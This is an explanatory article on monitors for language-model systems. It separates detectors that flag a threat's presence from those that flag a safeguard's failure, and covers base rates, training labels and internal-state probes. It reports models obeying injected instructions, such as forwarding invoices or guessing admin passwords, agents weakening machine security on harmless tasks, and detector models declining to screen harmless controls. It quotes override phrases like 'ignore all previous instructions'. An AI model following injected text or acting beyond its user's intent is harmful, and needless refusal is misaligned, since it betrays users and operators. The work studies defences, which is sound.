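# Threat Present or Safeguard Failed: What the Alarms of AI Monitors Detect

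## Two different events behind one alarm

Organisations that deploy large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, usually run other programs, called monitors, alongside them to watch for trouble. A monitor may read what users send in, what the model writes back, the actions the model takes through tools such as email, or the numbers the model computes internally. It raises an alarm when its score for a case passes a set level, which may stop a reply, delay an action or send the case to a person for review. The alarm can mean either that something dangerous reached the system or that the system failed to deal with it.

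Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from an outsider, contains a line telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to a given address and leave the message out of the summary. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, and intended to divert it from the user's task. On Monday the assistant summarises the mail and sends nothing. On Tuesday the same email arrives again, and the assistant forwards the invoices. A detector that scans incoming mail for injected instructions correctly raises an alarm on both days, with the same score because the text is the same. But the alarm doesn't show whether the assistant sent the invoices, even though Monday's attempt needs little more than a note in a log and Tuesday's requires somebody to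 track down the invoices.

Both outcomes, refusal and compliance, appear in test data. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) gave the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B documents to summarise, some containing an attacker's text. One set of meeting notes included an order to reveal the model's hidden instructions and explain how to bypass safety filters. The model declined and offered a summary of the meeting. A support ticket about travel expenses contained an "internal note" with a request for administrator addresses and default account names. The model supplied likely ones and also guessed at the initial passwords.

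### Threat, safeguard, failure

A *threat* is an input or situation that could lead the system to cause harm, such as a harmful request or an injected instruction, whatever the system then does. A *safeguard* is any layer meant to stop a threat from causing harm, whether the model's own training, a filter, a permission check or a human reviewer. A *failure*, or breach, occurs when a named safeguard does not stop the threat. Monday's email was a *resisted threat*, meaning that a threat was present and the safeguard handled it correctly.

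General security practice uses the word "threat" more broadly. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency, counts as a threat any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. It lists hostile attacks, human error, hardware faults and natural disasters as sources. By this definition, a vague instruction from a well-meaning user may also be a threat. A detector of injections or harmful requests covers a much narrower range of threats, which matters when harm has no attacker behind it.

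Deciding whether a model failed requires judging what it did. Gupta and Tembey counted an attack as successful only if the response visibly and materially complied with it, so a model that quoted the injected text, translated it or warned about it had not failed. Another language model compared each response with the attacker's request in two independent judgements, and doubtful cases went to a further round of adjudication.

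Threat and failure are separate yes-or-no questions, which gives four kinds of case.

| | No failure | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat present** | Resisted threat: the assistant reads the injected email and only summarises it | Breach: the assistant forwards the invoices |
| **No recognised threat** | Ordinary use: a clean inbox, a correct summary | Unprovoked harm: given a harmless task, the agent weakens the security of the user's machine |

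A *presence detector* is meant to detect whether a threat is there, so it should fire across the top row. A *failure detector* is meant to detect whether the safeguard has failed or is about to fail, so it should fire down the right-hand column. Both should stay silent during ordinary use and fire during a breach, so testing on those two cases alone cannot show which kind a detector is.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found a plain case of this in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the output of the agents' tools. Five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of the recorded runs where the attack succeeded and in none of the runs without an attack, so a rule that searches for these phrases separates hijacked agents from unattacked ones almost perfectly.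 But the phrases also occur in 94.7% of the 4,987 runs where the attack failed. When those runs are included, only about a third of the runs that the rule flags are hijacks. That is nearly the share of hijacks among all the attacks, so the rule detects attacks very well but gives almost no indication of whether they succeeded.

### Harm without an attacker

The bottom right-hand cell is easy to forget because no safeguard there let a recognised threat through. The failure was in the model's training to stay within the user's intentions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure in computer-use agents, which operate a machine through its screen and command line. In the paper's leading example, a user asks for a restricted account reached over SSH, a protocol for remote login. The agent switches on password login for the whole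 machine, which weakens the protection of every account on it. The researchers had slightly reworded the task to elicit such behaviour, but the request was still harmless, and no attacker had planted anything in what the agent read.

Jones and colleagues count conduct only if it is unsafe, departs from what the user wanted and arises from benign instructions in a benign environment. They exclude simple slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save. To find cases, they built a system that repeatedly rewords harmless tasks, using the agent's behaviour as feedback, while keeping the wording realistic and benign. It drew harmful conduct from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of its starting points for operating-system tasks and in 60.8% of those for tasks across several applications. Because these figures come from a determined search for failures, they don't estimate how often ordinary users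 meet the problem.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people who run them, sorts the harm agents do by the operator's intent. Its cases with benign operators include retry loops with no limit, mandates as broad as "resolve all complaints", and an agent that a web page has hijacked. The hijacked agent shows that a threat can be present even when the operator means well.

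When an agent goes wrong on a harmless task, even a very good presence detector has nothing to find, but a monitor of conduct might catch the failure. OpenAI runs such a monitor on its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the monitor reviews finished sessions for behaviour at odds with the user's intent or the company's security rules. It can flag such behaviour even when no attacker is involved.

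### Which layer failed

Most deployed systems have several safeguards, so "failed" is ambiguous unless it's clear which safeguard is meant. Suppose a user asks for a nerve agent recipe, framing the request cleverly enough that the model writes it despite being trained to refuse. An output filter, a program that checks replies before they go out, then blocks the text. The training failed, but the system as a whole worked because the user received nothing. Counting the filter's alarm as a breach of the system would make the service look worse than it is, but if the operator records it only as a success, nobody learns that the model can be talked into writing such recipes.

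Some detectors catch the failure of one layer before the whole system fails. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gives an agent decoy tools, with names like "export all user data", that no legitimate task would need. It also checks the values that the agent passes to real tools, such as account numbers, against a list of approved ones. An agent that calls a decoy has almost certainly started to follow someone else's instructions, which means the model layer has failed. But the decoys do nothing when called, and the check runs before the real tool does, so the system as a whole can still stop the attack.

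The reverse can also happen, when a filter misses an attack and the model resists it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) ran indirect injections past three publicly released detectors and then into two small open models that had no other defence. The attacks worked on the models a little over 40% of the time, so more than half of those that the detectors missed did no harm because the model resisted them. The detectors' verdicts also had little relation to whether an attack would succeed. For the two larger detectors, missed attacks succeeded 38% to 44% of the time and caught attacks would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time, with overlapping margins of error. The smallest detector caught too few attacks for a comparison. The success rate itself doesn't show how often attacks would work on stronger models with more layers of defence. The similar rates for caught and missed attacks are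 more informative, because an operator might well have assumed that a flagged attack was more dangerous.

### How the two events combine

For breaches that follow a threat, the two events multiply:

P(breach) = P(threat) × P(breach given threat)

P(threat) is the chance that a given request carries a threat, and P(breach given threat) is the chance that such a threat gets past the safeguard. Risk analysts have long used this split. NIST combines the likelihood that a threat event begins with the likelihood that it then does harm. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a standard for quantifying risk, derives the frequency of losses from the frequency of threat events and from "susceptibility", defined as "the probability that a threat event will become a loss event". The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* gives the example of a website under denial-of-service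 attack, whose owner needs to know how often attacks come and how often an attack takes the site down. Both frameworks follow the chain to actual harm, but for a single AI safeguard it ends earlier, when that safeguard fails. Multiplying the two probabilities leaves out unprovoked harm, which an operator has to add separately to get the total.

A presence detector helps estimate P(threat). A failure detector helps estimate P(breach), which is P(threat) multiplied by P(breach given threat), so it reveals P(breach given threat) only to someone who also knows how many threats there were. Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks a day and 2% succeed, causing 20 breaches. If an update weakens the model's resistance and the success rate rises to 20%, breaches rise to 200 a day, but the number of alarms from a presence detector that reads only incoming text doesn't change. If instead the model stays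 the same and attacks increase tenfold, breaches also reach 200, but presence alarms increase too. An operator with only a failure detector would see the same jump in both cases and couldn't tell whether to repair the model or go after the attackers.

Even P(breach given threat) depends partly on the attacker. In the FAIR standard, susceptibility depends on both the attacker's capability and the strength of the defence, so this probability can rise because attackers have improved.

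### What the scores measure

Some detectors are *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the values it computes on the way to an answer. Others read text or records of actions. Researchers evaluate all of them with the same few measures. *AUROC* is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures ranking and doesn't depend on an alarm threshold. Once a threshold is set, *recall* is the share of target events that raise an alarm, *precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of negative cases that raise an alarm.

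Each of these depends on what the tester counts as positive. An alarm on Monday's email is correct for a presence detector and a false positive for a failure detector. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, formalise this distinction by dividing inputs into three groups: clean inputs, inputs with an injection that the model resists, and inputs with an injection that the model follows. They compute the false-positive rate on the clean inputs and add a second measure, *FPR-S*, which is the share of inputs with resisted injections that a defence still rejects. They added it because users usually still want an email summarised when it contains an injected line, and a defence that blocks every detected injection prevents work the model would have done correctly. Their defence therefore predicts whether the model will follow an injection separately from whether an injection is present.

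### A million requests

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a day's alarms. A service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and 20 of the attacks succeed. Its presence detector catches 99% of both successful and unsuccessful attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean requests.

| Kind of request | Requests a day | Alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 999,000 | 999 |
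| Resisted attack | 980 | about 970 |
| Successful attack | 20 | about 20 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **about 1,989** |

About half of the alarms are real attacks, and about 1% are safeguard failures. A better presence detector would not raise that 1% much. Even with no false alarms, only 20 of its 990 alarms would be failures, or 2%, because only 2% of attacks succeed. Blocking every flagged request would stop the 20 breaches, but it would also turn away about 970 attacks that the model would have handled properly, an FPR-S of 99%, along with 999 clean requests, so whether to do it depends on how bad a breach is.

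The assumption that the detector catches successful and unsuccessful attacks equally well is also generous. At 99% recall, the detector misses ten attacks a day. If all ten were among the 20 that succeed, it would miss half of the safeguard failures and its recall would still be 99%.

A detector that targets safeguard failures no longer counts alarms on resisted attacks as correct, but its target is much rarer. With the same recall and the same false-positive rate, now measured over all requests that did not end in a breach, it would raise about 1,020 alarms, 20 of them correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be fifty times lower, about 0.002%.

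The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the target is. Axelsson (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. In computer security, Axelsson (1999) had already argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. The problem still exists, and Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite one operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

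The same arithmetic applies to detectors of hijacked agents. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, far more than a working service is likely to see. One of the detectors they trained reached an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%. They had trained it to detect successful hijacks and treat failed attacks as negatives, but it still flagged 21.8% of failed attacks, against 11.8% of benign sessions. Its precision would therefore shift with the number of failed attacks in the traffic even if nothing else changed.

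Correcting for rarity also requires the rate of the event the monitor is meant to detect. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting harmful model behaviour before it happens, reports precision at a base rate of 8%, taken from the share of malicious queries among real users. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that this is a rate of queries, not of model behaviour, and uses it as the closest available substitute. The substitution is exact only if every malicious query succeeds and no harmful behaviour occurs without one. In the invented service, where attacks outnumber breaches fifty to one, it would overstate the breach rate fiftyfold. A failure detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 99% when failures make up 8% of requests, but about 2% when there are 20 failures in a million requests.

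## How training labels decide what a detector detects

Developers train most detectors on labeled examples, usually with 1 for cases that should raise an alarm and 0 for the rest. Training adjusts the detector until its scores separate the two groups, so what it detects depends on what the labels record. A *presence label* records whether an example contains a threat, while an *outcome label* records what a particular model did when given the example.

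Presence labels come from how a dataset was built. A researcher who pastes an injected instruction into an email already knows it is there without running a model. Outcome labels take more work because someone has to run the model, save what it did and judge the result. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, describes how this difference affects the search for test data. Most prompt-injection datasets came with labels, whereas evaluators usually judge tool use in a working environment by checking whether the model carried out the right calls.

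In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of label to the same material. They took 6,000 prompts from four public sources, which supplied the presence labels, and had seven open models answer each one. Another language model then judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. After the team dropped 56 unclear cases, 41,944 prompt-reply pairs remained. In the sources, 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were judged harmful. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, hardly more than expected by chance.

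Part of that gap comes from what "malicious" means. About 84% of the prompts with that label came from two injection datasets, where it means an attempt to override the model's instructions. A model can obey such a prompt without writing anything harmful, and the judge would then probably record no failure even though the injection had worked.

The failures also depended heavily on the model. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful reply from at least one model, but 159 of these drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no Llama or Qwen model did. A label meaning "this prompt leads to failure" therefore applies only to the model it was made for, and an update to that model can make it wrong. Adding an eighth model to the study would require 6,000 new replies and a judgement of each, but every presence label would still be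 correct.

An outcome label stays true of the reply it describes, since a working recipe for a poison is harmful whichever model wrote it. Old replies are therefore useful for training an *exchange classifier*, which judges a model's reply together with the request that prompted it. They are much less useful for predicting which requests the next model will mishandle.

Mishra and colleagues also retrained existing detectors on their outcome labels. One of them, ProtectAI's injection detector, originally had a precision of 8% on harmful replies when it saw only the prompt. After training on prompts and replies together, it had a precision of 64% and a recall of 76%. When the researchers hid the replies again at test time, precision was still 46%, presumably because the detector had learned which prompts these seven models tend to mishandle. Some of the gain must come from training on the same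 four sources, so it would probably shrink on unfamiliar prompts.

The choice of negative examples also affects what a detector detects. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes trained with standard presence labels. In applications seen in training, the probes caught the attacks but also flagged a median of 80% of the matching clean cases and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Training with matched negatives reduced these false alarms, but the retrained probes missed more attacks in new applications. Presence labels therefore don't guarantee even a good presence detector. Outcome labels are often missing. Gupta and Tembey compared five injection detectors that read models' internal states, and none had been trained on outcome labels.

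### Two kinds of injection monitor

A detector's name is a poor guide to what it detects. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt injection monitor" for agents. The monitor finds the passages that most influenced the agent's latest action, then gives them to a language model along with the user's task, the action and a set of rules. In the paper's example, the user wants to pay an electricity bill, and the retrieved text contains an instruction to send money to another account first. The agent has so far only made a harmless tool call to look up a date. The monitor describes the call as neutral but still reports an injection.

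That verdict is correct by the paper's definition, because the monitor's task is to decide whether the context contains malicious instructions. It may also be useful, since the agent could still send the money at its next step. But it is a presence verdict, even though the monitor's input includes the agent's action. Wang and colleagues trained the monitor for this task by rewarding it for correctly deciding whether an injection existed and for extracting its text.

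OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, an undated documentation page, describes a check that mainly targets the agent's conduct. Before a tool runs, the check compares the proposed call with the user's goal. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire money, the check blocks the transfer. According to the documentation, the check does not flag refusals or reasonable but suboptimal actions. In the earlier example, AgentWatcher should raise an alarm on Monday's email, but OpenAI's check should not. Both should raise an alarm on Tuesday, when the assistant tries to forward the invoices.

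The same product has a second check, which flags unrelated material in what tools return, such as a bank balance in a weather report. This check can raise an alarm before the agent has done anything wrong, so even within one product an operator needs to know which check fired.

Meta's *Alignment Check* describes a monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's stated objective. Developers can layer it with PromptGuard, a separate classifier that looks for attacks in text.

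OpenAI's test data also shows an easier way to get labels for conduct. Each test case is a simulated conversation paired with the verdict the check should give. The writer decides whether the agent misbehaves, so nobody has to run an agent or judge it afterwards. The check's default model reached an AUROC of 0.993 on 1,000 synthetic cases, half of them positive. This measures how well the model recognises scripted misconduct, which may be more obvious than misconduct by real agents.

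### Labels for traces, turns and chunks

Suppose a user asks for malware, the model refuses, and the user then asks for help with a spreadsheet. A single label for the whole conversation, often called a *trace* label, would be "harmful". Training a detector on that label gives it no information that the refusal and the spreadsheet request were fine. A *turn* label covers one turn, as in the probes of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++. A *chunk* label covers a shorter passage with a single purpose.

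*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained on labels for chunks of conversation. The probe reads the activations of Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI, and produces a harm score at every token (a small unit of text). A language model first divided each conversation into chunks wherever the intent or behaviour changed. A judge then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, using only the conversation up to that point. When uncertainty left more than one verdict possible, the chunk got no label.

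This procedure labels a harmful request and the model's response separately, so a refusal counts as harmless even in the middle of an attack. The team couldn't copy the labels from the attackers' objectives, because a harmful objective can still end in a refusal. The judge could also group harmful reasoning and the tool call that followed into one chunk, so that an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct. This suits a monitor meant to act before the tool runs.

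The training set held 52,387 conversations from automated attacks, real deployment and outside vendors. Of their 1,041,072 labelled chunks, 233,735 were harmful. For the main test, the team set the alarm thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless validation conversations would trigger an alarm. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations and flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations. With a stricter 1% limit, it caught 65.0% of the harmful chunks.

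A harmful request is a threat, while harmful assistance means that the model's refusal training has failed. The probe had a separate threshold for each and was somewhat better at detecting harmful requests.

| Detector and setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful assistance caught |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe, 5% | 94.7% | 92.4% |
| Iris Cyber Probe, 1% | 71.4% | 62.3% |
| Kimi K3 reading the text, 5% | 84.9% | 67.5% |
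| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reading the text, 5% | 81.3% | 39.4% |

The gap was much wider for the general-purpose language models used as text monitors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash missed most of the failures, which a recall figure that pools requests and assistance would hide.

Alfano and colleagues also trained pairs of probes that were identical except that one used chunk labels and the other used trace labels. They scored the probes by AUROC restricted to false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still chance. In the first pair, the chunk-label probe scored 0.900 on requests and 0.863 on assistance, while the trace-label probe scored 0.641 and 0.614. On whole conversations, the trace-label probe scored higher, at 0.958 against 0.947. Trace labels would therefore suit an operator who only wants a list of suspicious sessions, but a system that must let a refusal through and stop a harmful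 answer needs chunk labels.

Even with chunk labels, the probe flagged harmless chunks more often when they appeared in harmful conversations. At the 5% setting, it flagged 21.0% of them, compared with 0.80% of the chunks in entirely harmless conversations. Some of these alarms may be correct, because the researchers inspected flagged chunks and found that many seemed to contain harm the judge had missed. They did not correct the labels, so it remains uncertain how often the probe mistakes a resisted threat for a failure.

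### Separate labels for request, reply and refusal

Guard models, which are language models trained to classify other models' conversations, often assign several labels to each exchange. WildGuard, GuardReasoner and Qwen3Guard separately label whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. Together, these three labels distinguish most of the cases that a single "unsafe" label would merge. *GLiGuard* (2026), a newer guard, reports results on requests and replies as separate tasks.

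| Request | Reply | Refusal? | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | Yes | Resisted threat |
| Harmful | Harmless | No | A safe alternative, or a useless answer |
| Harmful | Harmful | No | Breach |
| Harmful | Harmful | Yes | Breach in a reply that also contains a refusal |
| Harmless | Harmful | No | Unprovoked harm |
| Harmless | Harmless | Yes | Needless refusal |
| Harmless | Harmless | No | Ordinary use |

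Training data doesn't always cover the whole table. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. Of its 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GuardReasoner's training set, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard trained on such data can learn to treat a refusal phrase as evidence of safety even when harmful text accompanies it. The second row of the table may also have few examples, and another dataset, Aegis2, was supplemented with 5,200 synthetic safe replies that explain the danger and offer other help.

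Developers can also combine existing labels into a new one. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) define a "policy mismatch" as a harmless request that the model refused or a risky one that it did not refuse. A weighted sum of a risk score and a refusal score detected mismatches with an AUROC of 0.906. A classifier that could also multiply the scores reached 0.976, because whether a refusal is a mismatch depends on how risky the request is. But the combined label does not reflect the content of the reply, so it counts a safe alternative offered to a would-be attacker as a mismatch and misses a harmful answer to a harmless question.

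### Judging whether an attack succeeded

Every outcome label depends on a rule for what counts as success. Gupta and Tembey required visible and material compliance, but some papers still use cruder rules. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of ten fixed strings, including "i'm sorry", "i can't" and "advise against". This rule would label a complete set of harmful instructions a refusal if it began "I'm sorry to hear that", and it would miss a refusal worded "That's something I won't help with". Such errors may matter little when comparing averages, but a detector trained on these labels would learn to detect apologies instead of refusals.

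Some replies neither refuse nor help. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) puts incoherent or off-topic output in a third category, "degenerate", beside refusals and successful bypasses. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) separates a "non-response" from a refusal and a full response. A garbled attempt at a harmful answer counts as a failure if the safeguard is the model's training to refuse, but not if the question is whether the attacker got any help. Labelers with only two categories have to put garbled replies in one of them, and counting them as refusals would make a malfunctioning model look safe.

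For agents, a program can sometimes assign the label by checking whether the forbidden action took place. This avoids relying on a judge's opinion, but an agent that has stopped using its tools would always pass, so testers also need to check whether it still completes the user's task.

When training labels have to come from a judge, the judge's errors become part of what the detector is trained to detect. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 of their pairs. The two agreed on 92.57% of them, but one marked 161 replies as harmful and the other 103. The language model that labelled the full corpus marked 163. The failure rate in this sample could differ by more than half depending on whose labels the researchers used. The problem is worse when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of the roughly 40,400 harmless replies in the full corpus as harmful, it would add about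 400 false failures to a set of 1,535.

### When the detector itself refuses

When a language model used as a detector declines to answer, the tester must decide how to count the refusal. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three Claude models to judge 844 protein sequences in *BioFirewall*, a study of screening for genome-editing plans. The sequences included 482 safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 harmless controls. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 399 of the stand-ins and 136 of the controls, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 stand-ins and 24 controls.

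The study reports its results in two ways. The first leaves out every sequence the model declined to judge, and the second counts declining as an alarm. The counts also allow a third calculation, for a system whose software proceeds unless the model gives an explicit warning.

| | Declined cases left out | Declining counts as an alarm | Declining counts as no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 5:** toxin stand-ins caught | 2.4% | 83.2% | 0.4% |
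| **Sonnet 5:** controls flagged | 0% | 37.6% | 0% |
| **Opus 4.8:** toxin stand-ins caught | 28.1% | 83.0% | 6.6% |
| **Opus 4.8:** controls flagged | 1.5% | 8.0% | 1.4% |

The models' answers are the same in all three columns. One of the last two columns describes a real deployment where the software stops when the model declines to judge a case, and the other describes one where the software carries on. The first column describes neither kind of deployment, because it covers only the cases the model judged, which were disproportionately harmless.

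The 83% figures don't show that the models can recognise a toxin. Ali and colleagues treat declining as a policy response that tends to accompany hazard, not as a judgement that the sequence is hazardous. Opus declined 76% of the toxin stand-ins and 7% of the controls, so its refusals were informative about whether a threat was present. Sonnet's were less informative because it also declined 38% of the controls. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a verdict on all 844 sequences and cleared every toxin stand-in, so its detection rate is zero under any of the three conventions.

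## What a model's internal signals reveal about threat and compromise

A detector trained on presence labels could still track failures if the part of the model it reads changes more when an attack works than when the model resists it. Gupta and Tembey looked for this when they compared five methods that read a model's internal state. They gave each of two open models 2,000 prompts with injected instructions and judged whether the replies complied. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B followed 800 of the injections and resisted 1,200, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it followed 569 and resisted 1,431. Every prompt had a trusted task followed by a block marked as external content, including the 1,000 harmless prompts that served as the negative cases throughout. The researchers fixed every detector's scores before attaching the outcomes, so the outcomes couldn't influence the detectors.

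### What the five methods read

As a model processes text, each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. This list, called the residual stream, carries forward what earlier layers computed. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on the residual stream at the last token of a document. They reasoned that an email or web page normally holds information, while an injection is an instruction, and that a model trained to follow instructions should represent the difference. Half of their 20,000 training texts had an instruction pasted in. The original PIShield does not take the user's task as input, so it detects instructions in a document without checking whether they conflict with that task.

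Researchers at Anthropic developed J-Lens, short for Jacobian lens. It translates activations from the middle of the model into words the model may be about to use, by estimating how a change at one layer would affect the last. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on how prominently words such as "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" appeared in the J-Lens output. The classifier also uses the first 20 tokens of the reply, whereas the other four methods need only the prompt.

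Attention Tracker uses attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. A model computes many sets of these weights in parallel, and each set belongs to an attention head. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that during an attack some heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the injected one. They located these heads by comparing 30 ordinary sentences with the same sentences followed by an order to ignore the previous instruction. In the version that Gupta and Tembey tested, each selected head receives a focus score:

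focus = attention to the task / (attention to the task + attention to the external content)

The alarm score is one minus the average focus. A head that gives the task a weight of 0.3 and the external content 0.1 has a focus of 0.75. If every selected head did the same, the alarm score would be 0.25, or 0.75 if the weights were reversed.

A conversation has labelled parts, such as the operator's system message, the user's messages and tool output. Role Confusion trains its probes on identical text placed in different parts, so they detect how the model represents a text's role, not its topic. In this experiment, the score measured how strongly the model represented the external content as a system message, which normally carries the most authority.

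The fifth method is a probe from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It reads the residual stream just before the model starts its reply and predicts whether the latest tool result contained an injection.

### Opposite results for successful and resisted attacks

The table gives each method's AUROC against the harmless prompts, separately for the attacks that the model followed and those it resisted.

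| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, resisted | Gemma, successful | Gemma, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones, and the reverse was true for the other three. On Gemma, J-Lens barely beat chance at detecting successful attacks, even though it had access to the start of the reply.

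A single overall score would have hidden this. With all 2,000 Qwen attacks pooled, PIShield scored 0.793 and Attention Tracker 0.794, although the two tend to miss different attacks. The pooled score is an average of the two outcome scores, weighted by how many attacks succeeded, which was 40% here. If only 2% had succeeded, as in the invented service with a million requests, PIShield's pooled score would be 0.893 and Attention Tracker's 0.696. PIShield would therefore score higher on a benchmark made up mostly of resisted attacks, even though it is much weaker on the successful attacks, which are the ones that do harm.

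Each of these figures compares attacks only with harmless prompts, so none measures how well a detector separates successful attacks from resisted ones. If every attack in both groups scored higher than every harmless prompt, each group would have an AUROC of 1, even if the detector could not tell the two groups apart. The average scores are consistent with the table. On Qwen, Attention Tracker averaged 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for resisted ones, while PIShield averaged 0.594 for successful attacks and 0.856 for resisted ones. But Gupta and Tembey report no AUROC for successful versus resisted attacks, a comparison Qin and colleagues did make when they tested BASIS.

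An operator also cannot treat a low PIShield score as a sign of compromise, because harmless prompts score low too and vastly outnumber successful attacks.

### Recognition and influence

Gupta and Tembey suggest that the two groups of methods detect different processes. PIShield and J-Lens may respond when the model recognises an attack, and recognition may help the model refuse. The meeting notes in the test data told the model to ignore all previous instructions and enter "unrestricted expert mode", an order that is easy to recognise and refuse. The "internal note" in the travel-expenses ticket looked more like ordinary business, and the model followed it. Attention Tracker and Role Confusion may instead respond to the injected text's influence, since a model must draw on that text to carry out the instruction it contains.

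Earlier results fit the second half of this account. Hung and colleagues found that more successful types of attack pulled more attention away from the user's instruction. Gupta and Tembey report that in the original Role Confusion experiments, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model represented the injected text least like a user's message, and 70% of the time when it represented the text most like one. Those experiments measured resemblance to a user's message, not to a system message, so they support the general idea more than this particular score.

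The exposure probe is harder to explain this way. Its training labels recorded whether an injection was present, as PIShield's did, and both methods read the residual stream at the end of the prompt. If presence labels made a detector favour resisted attacks, the exposure probe should have favoured them too, but it favoured successful ones on both models, by a wide margin on Gemma. One remaining difference is that the exposure probe learned from agents working through tasks with tools, while PIShield learned from pairs of clean and injected prompts. The kinds of attack in each training set may therefore explain part of the split that the researchers attribute to recognition and influence.

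Even for PIShield and J-Lens, the results show only that their signals are stronger when attacks fail. A crude attack might be easy to detect and easy to resist for unrelated reasons. If so, strengthening the model's recognition of attacks would not improve its defences. An experiment could settle this by strengthening or suppressing the signal inside the model and checking whether refusals change. Gupta and Tembey recommend such interventions, along with comparisons between closely matched attacks, but have not run them.

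### How much the test conditions matter

The researchers obtained some of the successful attacks by taking ones that had failed, adding a line that told the model to treat the embedded instruction as "the controlling request", and keeping versions that worked. These made up 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma, or about two-fifths of Gemma's. A detector that responded to the added line would therefore seem to detect success.

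An AUROC against fixed controls is an average over the attacks, so the largest effect these replacements could have had can be calculated. Even if all 234 replacements on Gemma outscored every harmless prompt on Attention Tracker, the remaining 335 successes would have an AUROC of about 0.81. Putting the discarded originals back with perfect scores would raise the resisted attacks to at most about 0.69. Attention Tracker's higher scores for successful attacks therefore don't depend on the replacements. On Qwen, the same worst-case calculation leaves the direction of the difference unchanged for all five methods, though only just for J-Lens. On Gemma, it does so only for Attention Tracker and the exposure probe, so the selection alone could in principle explain the other three results.

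A more serious limit is that every prompt clearly marked where the task ended and the external content began, which real agent sessions often don't. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on five smaller models in different settings. Attention Tracker averaged 0.97 on short prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, where the injections sit inside long tool outputs. Choosing the attention heads from AgentDojo examples raised the AgentDojo average only to 0.62.

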